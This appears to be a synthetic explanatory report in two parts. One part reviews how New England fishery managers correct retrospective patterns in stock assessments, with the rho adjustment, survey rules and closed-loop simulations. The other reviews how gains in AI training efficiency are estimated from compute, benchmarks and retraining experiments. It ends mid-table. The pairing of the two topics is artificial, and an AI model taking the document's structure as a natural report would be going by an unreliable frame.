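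Many back-up methods rely on the trend in a survey. One rule sets the next catch limit by multiplying the average catch of the last three years by e^λ, where λ is the slope of the smoothed survey index on a logarithmic scale. If the index has been rising by 5% a year, the limit is 5% above that average. The rule doesn't require an estimate of natural mortality or of the total number of fish.

The New England Fishery Management Council's advisory committee used such a rule for Georges Bank cod after reviewers rejected the age-based assessment in 2015. By 2019 the survey trend gave a multiplier of 0.936, which reduced an average catch of about 1,880 tonnes to a limit of 1,762 tonnes. According to the council's memo, the committee had previously treated the rule's output as the overfishing limit and set the acceptable catch at 75% of it. This time a majority used the output as the acceptable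 catch and declared the overfishing limit unknown, partly for consistency with other stocks assessed by similar methods.

Two groups dissented. Some members wanted to keep the 25% reduction, which would have given 1,322 tonnes, because the stock was in poor condition and the surveys were still falling. The social scientists on the committee opposed any cut, because fishermen had told them that cod were getting harder to avoid and that recreational catches were growing, and because they thought the calculations were too uncertain to justify more damage to fishing communities.

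For witch flounder, scientists used a different back-up method. They estimated biomass directly from surveys and allowed the fleet to take 4.9% of it, the average share caught between 2007 and 2015. This produced a catch limit of 1,483 tonnes, which implies a stock of about 30,000 tonnes.

Rejecting a model removes the visible pattern, but the cause may remain. Managers who switch to a survey rule are assuming that the cause won't also distort the rule's results. Legault and colleagues say nobody had formally evaluated this assumption before their study. If a survey's catchability doubles, a method like the one for witch flounder will double its biomass estimate and keep it too high. A trend rule will raise the limit while catchability is rising and stop when it levels off, but nothing in the rule will bring the limit back down. Scientists can't calculate a retrospective pattern with the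 simpler method used for the two windowpane flounder stocks, so they can't use ρ to detect a problem.

Managers also lose the information that a full assessment would have given them. Most survey rules can't estimate how large the stock should be, so scientists can't say whether it is overfished, and managers can't apply a control rule that lowers F as the stock shrinks. Getting a usable model back can take years. Fisheries and Oceans Canada (2026) reports that Georges Bank cod had lacked a functioning population model since 2018. The department began work on a replacement in 2023, and the resulting models cover both the whole bank, which the US uses for its domestic assessments, and the smaller eastern area used for joint Canada-US advice.

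## Whether the corrections work

Managers often adjust catch advice for a retrospective pattern without knowing whether this will help the fishery meet its goals, as Keizer (2015) noted in a thesis at Simon Fraser University. Most tests of these adjustments have used New England stocks, which assessments tend to overestimate. For those stocks, the rho adjustment usually reduces overfishing but is often too small to end it.

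### Adjusted forecasts and estimates

One way to test the adjustment is to forecast from old data and see how the forecast turned out. In *Retrospective forecasting*, Brooks and Legault (2016) removed one to seven years of data from the assessments of 12 groundfish stocks and projected each stock forward from the shortened run. They compared the projections with a VPA that used all the data. Projected SSB and catch were generally too high, and the error was nearly always larger for catch.

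Most of the error came from the estimated number of fish at each age when the projection began. Recruitment mattered more after the third year, when fish generated by the projection began to outnumber those scientists had sampled. Brooks and Legault tried several adjustment factors, but a sizeable error remained.

This was an easy test for the adjustment because it used only differences between runs of one model, which are what ρ measures. Wiedenmann and Jensen (2019) point out in *Could recent overfishing of New England groundfish have been prevented?* that the peels did not always match the assessments managers had used at the time. Later assessments also changed many of the 2008 estimates used as the benchmark.

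Miller and Legault simulated a yellowtail flounder stock, so they could compare the assessment's estimates with the true values. Adjusting the terminal-year estimates made them more accurate when the assessment missed a change in natural mortality and less accurate when the assessment was right, but the loss was generally smaller than the gain. A manager who thinks the two cases are about equally likely should therefore adjust.

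Miller and Legault also tried using the confidence interval of ρ to decide when to adjust, but this worked no better than always adjusting. The result casts some doubt on triggers in general, though it doesn't directly test the Northeast's 90% trigger, which uses the confidence interval of the stock estimate instead.

A more accurate estimate also doesn't settle whether a stock is overfished. In the same simulations, how much the adjustment helped in judging the stock's status depended on its future productivity. If natural mortality has risen permanently, the stock may never reach its old target size, however accurately scientists estimate its current size.

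### Replaying New England's decisions

Wiedenmann and Jensen asked whether other rules would have prevented the overfishing in New England. They used the 2002, 2005 and 2008 assessments of nine stocks to recalculate the catch targets for 2004 to 2012 under 378 combinations of rules. They compared each target with the overfishing limit implied by the latest assessment that had passed review.

The original targets were more than double that limit 71% of the time. In about a third of cases, a fleet that caught its full target would have taken at least 95% of the fish available to it.

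The rho adjustment alone lowered the typical target by 15%, but most targets needed to fall by more than half. Across the nine stocks, the original targets averaged 5.3 to 5.9 times the overfishing limit, depending on the period, and the adjusted targets still averaged 3.5 to 4.5 times the limit.

Wiedenmann and Jensen also tried an adjustment based on published assessments instead of peels. If a new assessment showed that the previous one had overestimated the stock, they assumed the new one was too high by the same proportion. This lowered the typical target by 23%. It reduced the ratio of target to overfishing limit by 27% for 2006 to 2009, the same as the rho adjustment, and by 50% for 2010 to 2012, compared with 26% for the rho adjustment.

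An adjustment based on a single past revision is more erratic than one based on the average of several, and its effect varied more from case to case.

Most projections started from an overestimate of the stock and then predicted growth. Basing the target on the terminal-year estimate, with no projected growth, lowered the typical target by 37%, more than any adjustment to abundance did. Combining this with the rho adjustment and a stricter control rule reduced overfishing much further. The ramp in the table is a version of P* that widens the safety margin as a stock falls below its target size.

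| Rules used to set the target | How often the target caused overfishing | Total target compared with the actual catch, without Georges Bank haddock |
|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 91% | 52–67% higher |
| No forecast, rho adjustment, 75% of F_MSY | 63% | 19–31% lower |
| No forecast, ramp | 41% | 35–44% lower |
| No forecast, ramp, rho adjustment | 25% | 51–60% lower |

Ignoring the forecast made the catch target for Georges Bank haddock worse. After the 2008 assessment, the stock was above its target size and projected to decline, so basing the catch target on the earlier, higher estimate raised it from 10 to 23 times the overfishing limit. The New England council's later method avoids this mistake by using the lowest projected catch for all three years.

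The replay favoured caution in several ways. Wiedenmann and Jensen chose stocks with a history of excessive targets, for which almost any rule that lowers catches will look good. They made no upward adjustments when ρ was negative, so the replay did not test how well those work. The benchmark may also be wrong, as in their earlier study. For flatfish, estimates calculated directly from the surveys matched or exceeded the model's. If the stocks were larger than the benchmark implies, the original targets were less excessive than they appear.

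An earlier report to the council by Wiedenmann and Jensen used ten stocks to examine how large an adjustment needs to be. Under the original approach, nine of the ten would have undergone overfishing more than half the time. A low adjustment reduced that number to five, a moderate one to four and a high one to two. Wiedenmann and Jensen favoured a low or moderate adjustment for most stocks, without projections, because it gave up less catch where past assessments had been fairly accurate.

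### Closed-loop simulation

A replay can't show how a rule would perform over decades. If managers lower the catch one year, more fish survive, which changes the next survey, the next assessment and the next catch limit. Scientists use closed-loop simulation to follow these effects. As in other simulations, an operating model supplies the true stock and imperfect data for an assessment. In a closed loop, the operating model also subtracts the resulting catch limit from the stock, projects the stock forward in time and generates new data for the next assessment.

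The earlier example of a survey whose catchability doubled can be turned into a small closed loop. As before, the true stock is 1,000 tonnes at the start of 2021, the survey makes it look twice as large, and managers want the fleet to take a quarter of it each year. This time they divide each new estimate by 1 + ρ, with ρ calculated from every peel back to 2021.

| Start of year | ρ | Adjusted estimate (tonnes) | True stock (tonnes) | Share the fleet takes | True stock if managers never adjust (tonnes) |
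|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | none yet | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 1,000 |
| 2022 | 0.33 | 750 | 500 | 38% | 500 |
| 2023 | 0.38 | 454 | 313 | 36% | 250 |
| 2024 | 0.44 | 276 | 199 | 35% | 125 |
| 2025 | 0.50 | 174 | 130 | 33% | 63 |

By 2025 the adjustment leaves twice as many fish in the water, but the fleet is still taking a third of the stock instead of a quarter. Managers can't adjust in 2021 because the change has not yet produced any revisions. After that, ρ is always below the 1.00 needed to halve the estimate.

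The adjustment also weakens the signal it relies on. In this example, the estimates for past years fall only as recorded catches replace the inflated survey figure, so smaller catches produce smaller revisions. By 2025 ρ is 0.50, compared with 0.65 without any adjustment.

### Three versions of Gulf of Maine cod

Huynh and colleagues used closed-loop simulation to compare corrections when the cause of the retrospective pattern is unknown. They built three versions of the Gulf of Maine cod stock, one for each explanation that could largely remove the pattern from the real assessment.

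| Version of the stock | Natural mortality | True catch since 2009, compared with the records | True F_MSY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing catch | 0.2 throughout | 225% | 0.17 |
| Raised natural mortality | Rises from 0.2 to 0.45 between 1989 and 2007 | 100% | 0.11 |
| Both | Rises from 0.2 to 0.4 between 1989 and 2004 | 125% | 0.15 |

The simulated managers could use either of the two accepted cod models, one with constant natural mortality and one with rising natural mortality. Both models had a positive ρ, but it was larger in the constant-mortality model. Huynh and colleagues tested each model with and without the rho adjustment, and also tested the average of the two unadjusted catch limits. They ran every procedure 100 times on each version of the stock. Each run simulated 50 years, with a new assessment every three years.

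In the two versions with higher natural mortality, the stock generally crashed unless managers used the rho adjustment. Averaging the two limits didn't prevent this because both were too high. The unadjusted rising-mortality model did somewhat better than the other unadjusted procedures when both causes were present. With the rho adjustment, the stock avoided a crash, but overfishing was still more likely than not.

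Part of the remaining overfishing came from the control rule. The simulated managers aimed for 75% of F40%, a fishing mortality of about 0.13 when calculated with natural mortality at 0.2. In the version with raised natural mortality, anything above 0.11 was overfishing, so even a perfect estimate of the stock would have led to catch limits that were too high. Huynh and colleagues concluded that cod would need a lower fishing target as well as an adjustment.

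In the missing-catch version, the adjustment reduced overfishing under the constant-mortality model, but overfishing was still frequent. Under the rising-mortality model, the stock recovered to more than half its target size with or without the adjustment, even though the model had the cause wrong. The adjustment to that model reduced fishing mortality sooner but made overfishing slightly more likely over the whole 50 years. This was probably because ρ turned negative as the stock recovered, and the adjustment then raised the catch limit.

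Huynh and colleagues recommend the rho adjustment for cod as the best protection against the worst outcomes. Managers would still have to choose which model to adjust. The rising-mortality model did much better if missing catch had caused the retrospective pattern, and slightly worse if natural mortality had risen.

These results don't show that the rho adjustment is better than Legault's Rose approach, because Huynh and colleagues averaged two models that still had a retrospective pattern, while Rose averages models that no longer have one. They also didn't test the New England council's compromise for 2020 to 2022, which averaged an adjusted limit from one model with an unadjusted limit from the other. They left some suspected causes out of their cod stocks, including changes in survey catchability and the deaths of young cod in lobster traps. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental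 group, funded the work.

The choice of correction also affected how easily scientists could later find the cause. Huynh and colleagues tested whether two indicators, ρ and the proportion of mature fish in the survey, could identify which of three versions of the cod stock had produced a set of data. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The indicators identified the correct version 50–80% of the time with the adjusted constant-mortality model or either form of the rising-mortality model, but less than half the time with the unadjusted constant-mortality model or the average.

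The indicators worked mainly because they could distinguish missing catch from higher natural mortality. Where catch was missing, the stock could recover and more fish lived long enough to mature. The two versions with higher natural mortality looked too similar to tell apart.

### Pollock, where the stock was already healthy

Huynh and colleagues ran the same kind of test on New England pollock, with a different source of uncertainty. Large pollock can outswim a survey trawl, so nobody knows how many old fish the survey misses. The test used three versions of the stock, in which the survey was 5%, 50% or 100% as effective at catching the oldest fish as at catching the ages it catches best. The two available assessments assumed 50% and 100%.

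The choice of correction mattered much less for pollock than for cod. The stock was very likely to stay above half its target size under every procedure, even without an adjustment. The rho adjustment usually made overfishing less likely, but its main effect was to lower catches in the first decade. Averaging gave results between those of the two models it combined. The best choice therefore depends on how much catch managers are willing to give up for a small reduction in risk.

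ρ was positive for both stocks, so it couldn't tell managers that cod needed the adjustment and pollock hardly did. The difference came from the state of each stock. The pollock stock began well above its target size and all three versions were similarly productive, while natural mortality had made two of the three cod stocks much less productive. The largest sustainable catch was 14 times as high in the missing-catch version of cod as in the version with raised natural mortality.

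### When the adjustment misleads

Mazur, Cadrin and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Alternative Harvest Control Rules for New England Groundfish*, also tested the rho adjustment on their simulated cod stock, whose assessment missed both the rise in natural mortality and the effect of warming on recruitment. They ran each scenario 1,000 times under four control rules, simulating the years 2019 to 2040. They applied the adjustment whenever ρ for SSB was above 0.15 or below −0.15. With the adjustment, fishing mortality was lower, overfishing was less frequent, and SSB was higher from about the sixth year onwards.

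The adjustment helped this stock even though ρ eventually pointed in the wrong direction. It helped by reducing the catch, so at least some of the benefit came from caution rather than greater accuracy. A manager could get that part from a wider safety margin, without calculating ρ.

The adjustment also can't correct an error that produces no pattern. In a simulation of Georges Bank haddock, Mazur and colleagues gradually halved the survey's catchability as the water warmed. The assessment increasingly underestimated the stock, which reduced the fleet's catch, but ρ stayed close to zero. Ignoring warming's effect on cod recruitment also produced almost no pattern when it was the only error.

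Other corrections reduced overfishing in the same cod simulations. The New England council's committee had wanted to test holding the catch constant between assessments, and Mazur and colleagues did this by using the first year's projected catch for both years. The stock then spent roughly one to four fewer years overfished, depending on the control rule, and up to five fewer years undergoing overfishing. Updating the assessment every year instead of every two years reduced overfishing in the long run but increased it in the first five years under two of the four control rules.

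Replacing the assessment with a simpler method hasn't proved clearly better either. In closed-loop simulations with a known cause of error, Legault and colleagues compared a rho-adjusted assessment with 12 data-limited methods and a combination of several of them. No method performed best overall. A review panel that rejects an assessment because of its retrospective pattern therefore can't assume that the back-up method will prevent overfishing better.

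### The cost in lost catch

Fishing crews and ports lose income as soon as a catch limit falls, while any benefit comes later and is uncertain. Social scientists on the New England council's committee objected on these grounds to the proposed cut for Georges Bank cod in 2019. The replay of past decisions suggests how large the loss could be. Under the strictest combination in the table above, the targets for four of the nine stocks were less than 30% of the overfishing limit in most periods. A version that closed the fishery when a stock fell below a tenth of its target size would have stopped all fishing for some stocks.

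The loss can also spread to healthy stocks, because New England boats catch many species together. A fleet that reaches its limit for a scarce species may have to stop fishing for an abundant one. Wiedenmann and Jensen note that low limits for yellowtail flounder and cod already restrict the catch of haddock on Georges Bank. These tests treated each stock separately, so none of them counted this loss.

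The usual reply is that overfishing reduces the fleet's catch more in the long run. In Wiedenmann and Jensen's earlier reconstruction, meeting the fishing targets from 2004 would have reduced catches at first, but catches would have matched actual landings by 2007. That result depends on the stocks growing once fishing eases. In the simulations by Mazur and colleagues, where natural mortality and warming limited the cod's recovery, catches were lower with the rho adjustment in the first five years, the next five and the 11 after that, although the stock was larger.

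The reply is much stronger for the cod stocks that crashed in the simulations by Huynh and colleagues, because a crash also destroys future catches. The control rule in those simulations kept the same target for fishing mortality however small the stock became. Three of the four rules that Mazur and colleagues tested lowered fishing mortality as the stock shrank, which already provided some of the protection. Mazur and colleagues cite a 2014 simulation study by Deroba, which also found that the effect of the rho adjustment depends on the control rule. Deroba advised managers to consider the direction of the pattern and weigh short-term against long-term goals before adjusting.

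## How gains in AI training efficiency are estimated

Researchers usually estimate gains in algorithmic efficiency by measuring how much more capable AI models have become, subtracting the part that extra training compute can explain, and crediting the rest to better algorithms and data. Any error in measuring compute or capability therefore ends up in the efficiency estimate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this method to how economists estimate productivity growth, as the growth in output that growth in labour and capital can't explain.

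### Compute, capability and release date

Observational estimates are based on models that developers have already released. They require each model's training compute, capability score and release date. Epoch AI considers the shortage of good data on these the biggest reason the estimates vary so much.

Figures for training compute are often missing or wrong. If a developer publishes the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) and the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, outsiders can estimate the FLOP by multiplying the two numbers together and then by six. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) use this method in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* Many developers publish neither number, and Anthropic said in December 2026 that public estimates of training compute for its models had typically been too high.

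Most compute figures also cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They leave out post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions or reason through problems, and the compute used to train any older model that contributed. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and used 3% of its compute, but only because someone had already trained the larger model.

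Capability scores come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Once the leading models all score near the maximum, a benchmark can no longer distinguish them. Developers can also tune a model to do well on popular benchmarks without improving it as much at real work. Estimates of efficiency gains also depend on the target score. For image recognition, Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* found that the estimated pace could vary about tenfold between an easy and a difficult target.

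The release date is the easiest of the three to find, but it doesn't show when the developer worked out the methods. Comparing two models released close together can also give an absurd yearly rate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that were one month of progress, efficiency would be growing by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, per year.

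### Fitting capability to compute and time

Because benchmarks saturate, Ho and colleagues put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as the model's capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. Models tested on several benchmarks link the easy ones to the hard ones. On this scale, the original GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65.

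They then related capability to compute with the equation

C = k·log F + b

Here C is a model's capability, F is its training compute in FLOP and b is the quality of its software, meaning its algorithms and data. The slope k is the capability gained each time the natural logarithm of compute rises by one. Compute and software quality have both increased over time, so simply comparing old and new models can't separate their effects. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated k within families of models that one developer trained at different sizes with the same algorithms and data. Only three families had enough data for the main estimate. All three were versions of Meta's Llama, with four models each.

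The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 per year. To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would have to raise the natural logarithm of compute by 0.297 / 0.168 = 1.77 each year. That means multiplying compute by e^1.77, or about 6, which is the paper's central estimate of the yearly gain.

The result depends heavily on k, much as a stock estimate depends on catchability. The Llama 2 family's k of 0.20 gives 4× per year, while Llama 3.1's k of 0.12 gives 20×. A lower k raises the estimate in two ways: less of the observed improvement is attributed to compute and more to software, and matching each unit of that improvement takes more compute. Ho and colleagues didn't know why the Llama 3.1 value was so low. They also tried several other approaches.

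| Approach | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Slope from three Llama families, most capable models | 6× | 1–50× |
| Same slope, models with the best software | 9× | 3–40× |
| Slope from four families, distilled models included | 5× | 2–40× |
| Slope from all models, most capable models | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× |
| Least compute for a fixed capability | 10× (median) | 2–400× |
| Regression on compute and release date | 20× | 7–40× |

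The approach that takes its slope from all models has one of the narrowest ranges, but it probably underestimates the rate. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better software, so the slope overstates the effect of compute by including some of the gains from software. It is also hard to separate the two effects with the regression in the last row, because compute grew as software improved.

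All these figures count better data as part of the gain. Post-training improvements raise the capability scores, but developers publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to account for it properly. The main estimate leaves out models known to be distilled, but developers often don't say which models are distilled, so some may remain in the data.

Ho and colleagues also assumed that better software saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs, but they didn't have enough data to test this. The assumption is false for scale-dependent innovations, which are training improvements whose efficiency gains grow with the amount of compute used.

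### When some developers have better software

Many papers still rely on an estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and others, 2024). That paper used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months, a gain of 2.7× per year. In its statistical model, software quality depends only on the date, so all developers have equally good software at any given time.

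Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed how this assumption could distort the rate. Suppose developers with better software train on less data because they can beat their rivals without more. Their models do well despite the small datasets, so the statistical model underestimates the value of extra data and attributes too much of the improvement over the years to software. If the developers with the best software also have the largest datasets, the statistical model attributes some of the software's effect to data and underestimates progress in software. Whitfill gave reasons to expect either pattern.

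One comparison suggests that the 2024 rate was too high. In experiments that keep the algorithms fixed, the exponent for the benefit of extra data is about 0.37, but the 2024 paper estimated it at about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to this exponent, so a first calculation implies that the paper overstated progress about ninefold. This factor applies to the logarithmic growth rate, so dividing the whole estimate by it would reduce 2.7× per year to about 1.1×. Whitfill warned that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

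Whitfill also ran simulations that used the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 paper and assumed a true gain of 45% per year. The estimated gain was 16.5% when the correlation between software quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These figures depend on how much software quality varies among developers, which Whitfill had to assume. Anson Ho, the 2024 paper's lead author, wrote for Epoch AI that the objection was "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

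Developers seem to differ greatly in training efficiency. Mertens and colleagues analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and estimated a separate efficiency level for each major developer. Among smaller models, some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others. Even after adjusting for developer and release date, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. The efficiency gain common to all developers was 7.5× between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5× per year.

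Ho and colleagues' 2025 method avoids part of Whitfill's problem because all the models in a family have the same software. But this leaves only 12 models for estimating their main slope.

### Tracking the least compute for a fixed score

A more direct method is to choose a capability score and track the least compute that any developer has needed to reach it. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) combined Epoch AI's compute figures with an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each score from 5 to 65, in steps of 5, Scher found the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line through them.

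The median of these lines implies a gain of 16× per year, and the individual estimates range from 2× to 30,000×. An average weighted toward the scores Scher considered better measured implies about 60×. Scher's best guess, which also draws on other studies, was 20× per year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

Scher measured catch-up progress, which is how quickly others can repeat an achievement with less compute. Frontier progress is the amount by which better software improves the most capable models. Catch-up can be faster because followers know the goal is possible and can train on the leader's outputs. Scher therefore included distilled models, as well as gains from better data and post-training. Catch-up progress is closer than frontier progress to what a regulator needs to know to keep a threshold current.

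The compute figures still leave out the compute used to answer questions and the compute used in post-training, which Scher thought was less than a tenth of pretraining compute for most of the models. Scher compared two Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The second came out 7.5 months later and did better with about a tenth of the training compute. But it cost more to run because it wrote much longer answers, so part of the apparent saving in training had moved to running the model.

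Errors in the compute data can distort this method badly, because a model is likely to set a record if its compute is underestimated. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200× per year, largely because a couple of models had wrong figures. Rohin Shah, one of Ho's co-authors on the 2025 paper, suggested that the final result depended on two models with unusually high compute, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Scher removed both, which lowered the weighted average to 44× but left the median at 16×, and Shah withdrew that objection.

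Shah still thought the rate was too high as a measure of catch-up, because newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks or to have seen the questions in training, and more of them reason at length before answering. Scher and Shah nevertheless made similar forecasts for the year to September 2026. Scher expected the compute needed for a score of 65 to fall by a factor of 20, and Shah expected a factor of about 13.

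Estimates from the data that Mertens and colleagues collected vary widely with the method used. The least compute needed to score 15% on one benchmark fell 50-fold among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold with small developers included. Both figures are far above the common gain of 7.5×, because the model that needs the least compute at any date reflects an unusually efficient developer or an unusual model as well as general progress.

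### Retraining old and new recipes

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by training the models themselves. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) undid one improvement at a time in a small modern language model and measured how much more compute it then needed to predict text equally well. They also compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, a design it replaced after 2017.

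Most individual improvements saved less than half the compute. Multiplying their separate gains predicted a 21.7× gain over the LSTM, but the improvements together gave only 7.9×. Including other papers' estimates for improvements the experiments didn't cover brought the total to about 76×. The 2024 estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and others implied a gain of 22,000× between 2012 and 2023.

Scale could explain most of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs in a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9× to 29× as they required more accurate predictions. They extrapolated this trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical training run for a notable model in 2023, and divided the total gain into three parts:

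- Switching from the LSTM to an early Transformer saved a factor of 352.
- Dividing extra compute equally between larger models and more data, as the "Chinchilla" rule of 2022 advised, saved a factor of 3.7. Developers following the earlier "Kaplan" rule had put too much of it into larger models.
- Everything else saved a factor of 2.6.

Multiplied together, the gains come to about 3,360×, or 2.1× per year. The first two changes are scale-dependent and account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20×. The 3,360× estimate also relies on a long extrapolation, because the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP. When Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the measured difference in scaling by 25%, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

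Because efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured rate also depends on which older model is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. Compared with ordinary Transformers, these models are always about twice as efficient, so the yearly gain is zero. Compared with LSTMs, which fall further behind as compute increases, the same series improves by about 63% per year.

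These experiments covered pretraining only and didn't test better data, post-training or distillation. Patel and Han (2026) tested better data in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took a published training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on different combinations of the two, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data gave a gain of 12.0× over the six years and newer recipes gave 3.7×. The two gains were mostly independent, so they can be multiplied to give a combined gain of about 44×, or 1.9× per year.

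Patel and Han doubted that data would matter as much for larger models. A small model has little capacity to spare for poor text, so careful filtering helps it a lot, while a large model can learn from a bigger and messier collection. They also thought their method undervalued newer recipes, many of which keep very large training runs from breaking down. Such a recipe might save little compute at 10^19 FLOP but still be essential at 10^25 FLOP. The scores were noisy, and the experiment left out post-training.

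### A company's own scaling curve

AI companies can make a better comparison because they know their own compute and can retrain models with old recipes. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that they train models of several sizes with last year's software and plot how performance rises with compute. They would then use this scaling curve to estimate how much compute last year's software would have needed to match this year's model.

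In Davidson's invented example, a company trains its 2026 model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. According to the curve, the 2025 software would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match that model. The gain is 10^26 / (3 × 10^25), or about 3×. Davidson suspects that rumours of gains of 10× per year come from calculations like this one.

The comparison includes every difference between the two years' software, including better data. If the company compares finished models, it also includes post-training and distillation, but the result then depends on whether the company counts the compute used for those steps. Outsiders can't check any of this or give an uncertainty range for the rumoured 10× gain, and Davidson calls on companies to publish the figures.

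Because the reference is only a year old, scale-dependent innovations inflate the result much less than in a comparison with an LSTM, but they can still inflate it somewhat if the company's compute has grown over that year. To remove this effect, the company could train the 2026 software with the 10^25 FLOP it used in 2025. If the 2025 software would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the resulting model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5× instead of 3×.

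### Why the newest models are the least certain

The first model to reach a score sets the starting point for measuring catch-up, and outsiders need later models to estimate how fast the required compute falls. In Scher's data, which end in September 2025, only one model had set a record at a score of 65, so Scher could not fit a line. The scores of 50, 55 and 60 had two models each. Scher gave all four scores no weight in the average, which therefore depended on capabilities that developers had first reached by February 2025. Estimates for the terminal year of a stock assessment are weak for a similar reason.

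The other inputs are also least reliable for recent models. Developers may disclose compute late or never, and Scher had to leave out o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, because there was no good estimate of its compute. Older benchmarks are too easy for the newest models, while few models have done well on the benchmarks replacing them. Ho and colleagues think this probably led them to overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. They also tested how quickly their method would detect a doubling in the rate at which capabilities improve. With moderate noise, detection took two to three months, but the method also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations where the rate had not changed.

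Publication and reuse add further delay. Mertens and colleagues published in February 2026 but used models released up to March 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out the same month and gave a range of 2–6× per year from a 2024 study. In October 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* still used the estimate from models released up to 2023. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites a range of 3× to 60×.

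*AI software progress*, Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject up to September 2026, includes no estimate of the training rate newer than the one from February. Other recent figures measure something else. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) found that the price of using a model at a given level of performance had fallen 13-fold per year since 2023. That price also falls when chips get cheaper or companies compete harder. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) removed those two effects from an earlier set of prices, which reduced the fall from 5–10× per year to about 3×.

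OpenAI has also published how well 13 of its models predict a fixed set of OpenAI's code after pretraining. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. More compute and better software both reduce this error, so estimating an efficiency rate from it also requires knowing how much compute each model used. The error also doesn't reflect gains from post-training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same error after pretraining but capability scores of 127 and 149.

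## Whether the AI efficiency estimates drift in one direction

A retrospective analysis would be the best way to test for drift. It would apply one method to progressively longer records of AI models and check whether the estimate for 2023, for example, rose with each added year of releases. No published study appears to have done this for AI training efficiency, so the evidence for or against a drift is indirect.

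### The closest existing tests

In a related test in 2025, Ho and colleagues extended the trend in the best models' capability scores from the start of September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated the following year's scores. They had chosen a hard date to forecast from, because reasoning models appeared just afterwards. But this is a single peel, and it compares a forecast of capability with later scores rather than re-estimating efficiency for a past year.

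A full test should be feasible, since Ho and colleagues have published their code. They warn that fits with different amounts of data are hard to compare, because the capability scale has no natural zero or unit and they set both using one benchmark. But the efficiency rate doesn't depend on the unit. It equals e^(Δb/k), where Δb is the yearly rise in software quality and k is the capability gained from extra compute. If a new fit doubled every capability score, Δb and k would both double and the rate would stay the same.

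Their published figures allow a rough version of one peel. The method takes k from three families of Llama models, the newest of which, Llama 3.1, came out in July 2024. The two older families have an average k of 0.19 and a Δb of about 0.28, which gives e^(0.28/0.19), or 4.4× per year. Adding Llama 3.1 lowers the average k to 0.168 and raises the estimate to about 6×, but Ho and colleagues distrust that family's slope. This also isn't a true peel, because the values of Δb still come from the full dataset.

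The 2024 estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and others was about 3× per year, with a 95% interval of 1.8× to 6.3×. According to Epoch AI, a recalculation with newer data widened the interval to 1.5× to 64× and left the central estimate at about 3×, though it's unclear whether the central estimate was also refitted. With an interval that wide, a handful of peels could easily fall on one side by chance.

### Published estimates since 2020

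The early estimates rise over time. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7× per year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) found that the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition halved every nine months, an efficiency gain of 2.5× per year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a 95% interval for this estimate that converts to 1.4–8× per year. The 2024 paper estimated 2.7× per year for language models, which later work usually rounds to 3×.

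Since then the estimates have spread out. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derived a rate from the length of tasks AI models can complete. The other estimates in the table are covered in the account of methods above.

| Estimate | Year | What it measures | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2020 | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7× |
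| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2022 | Image recognition | 2.5× |
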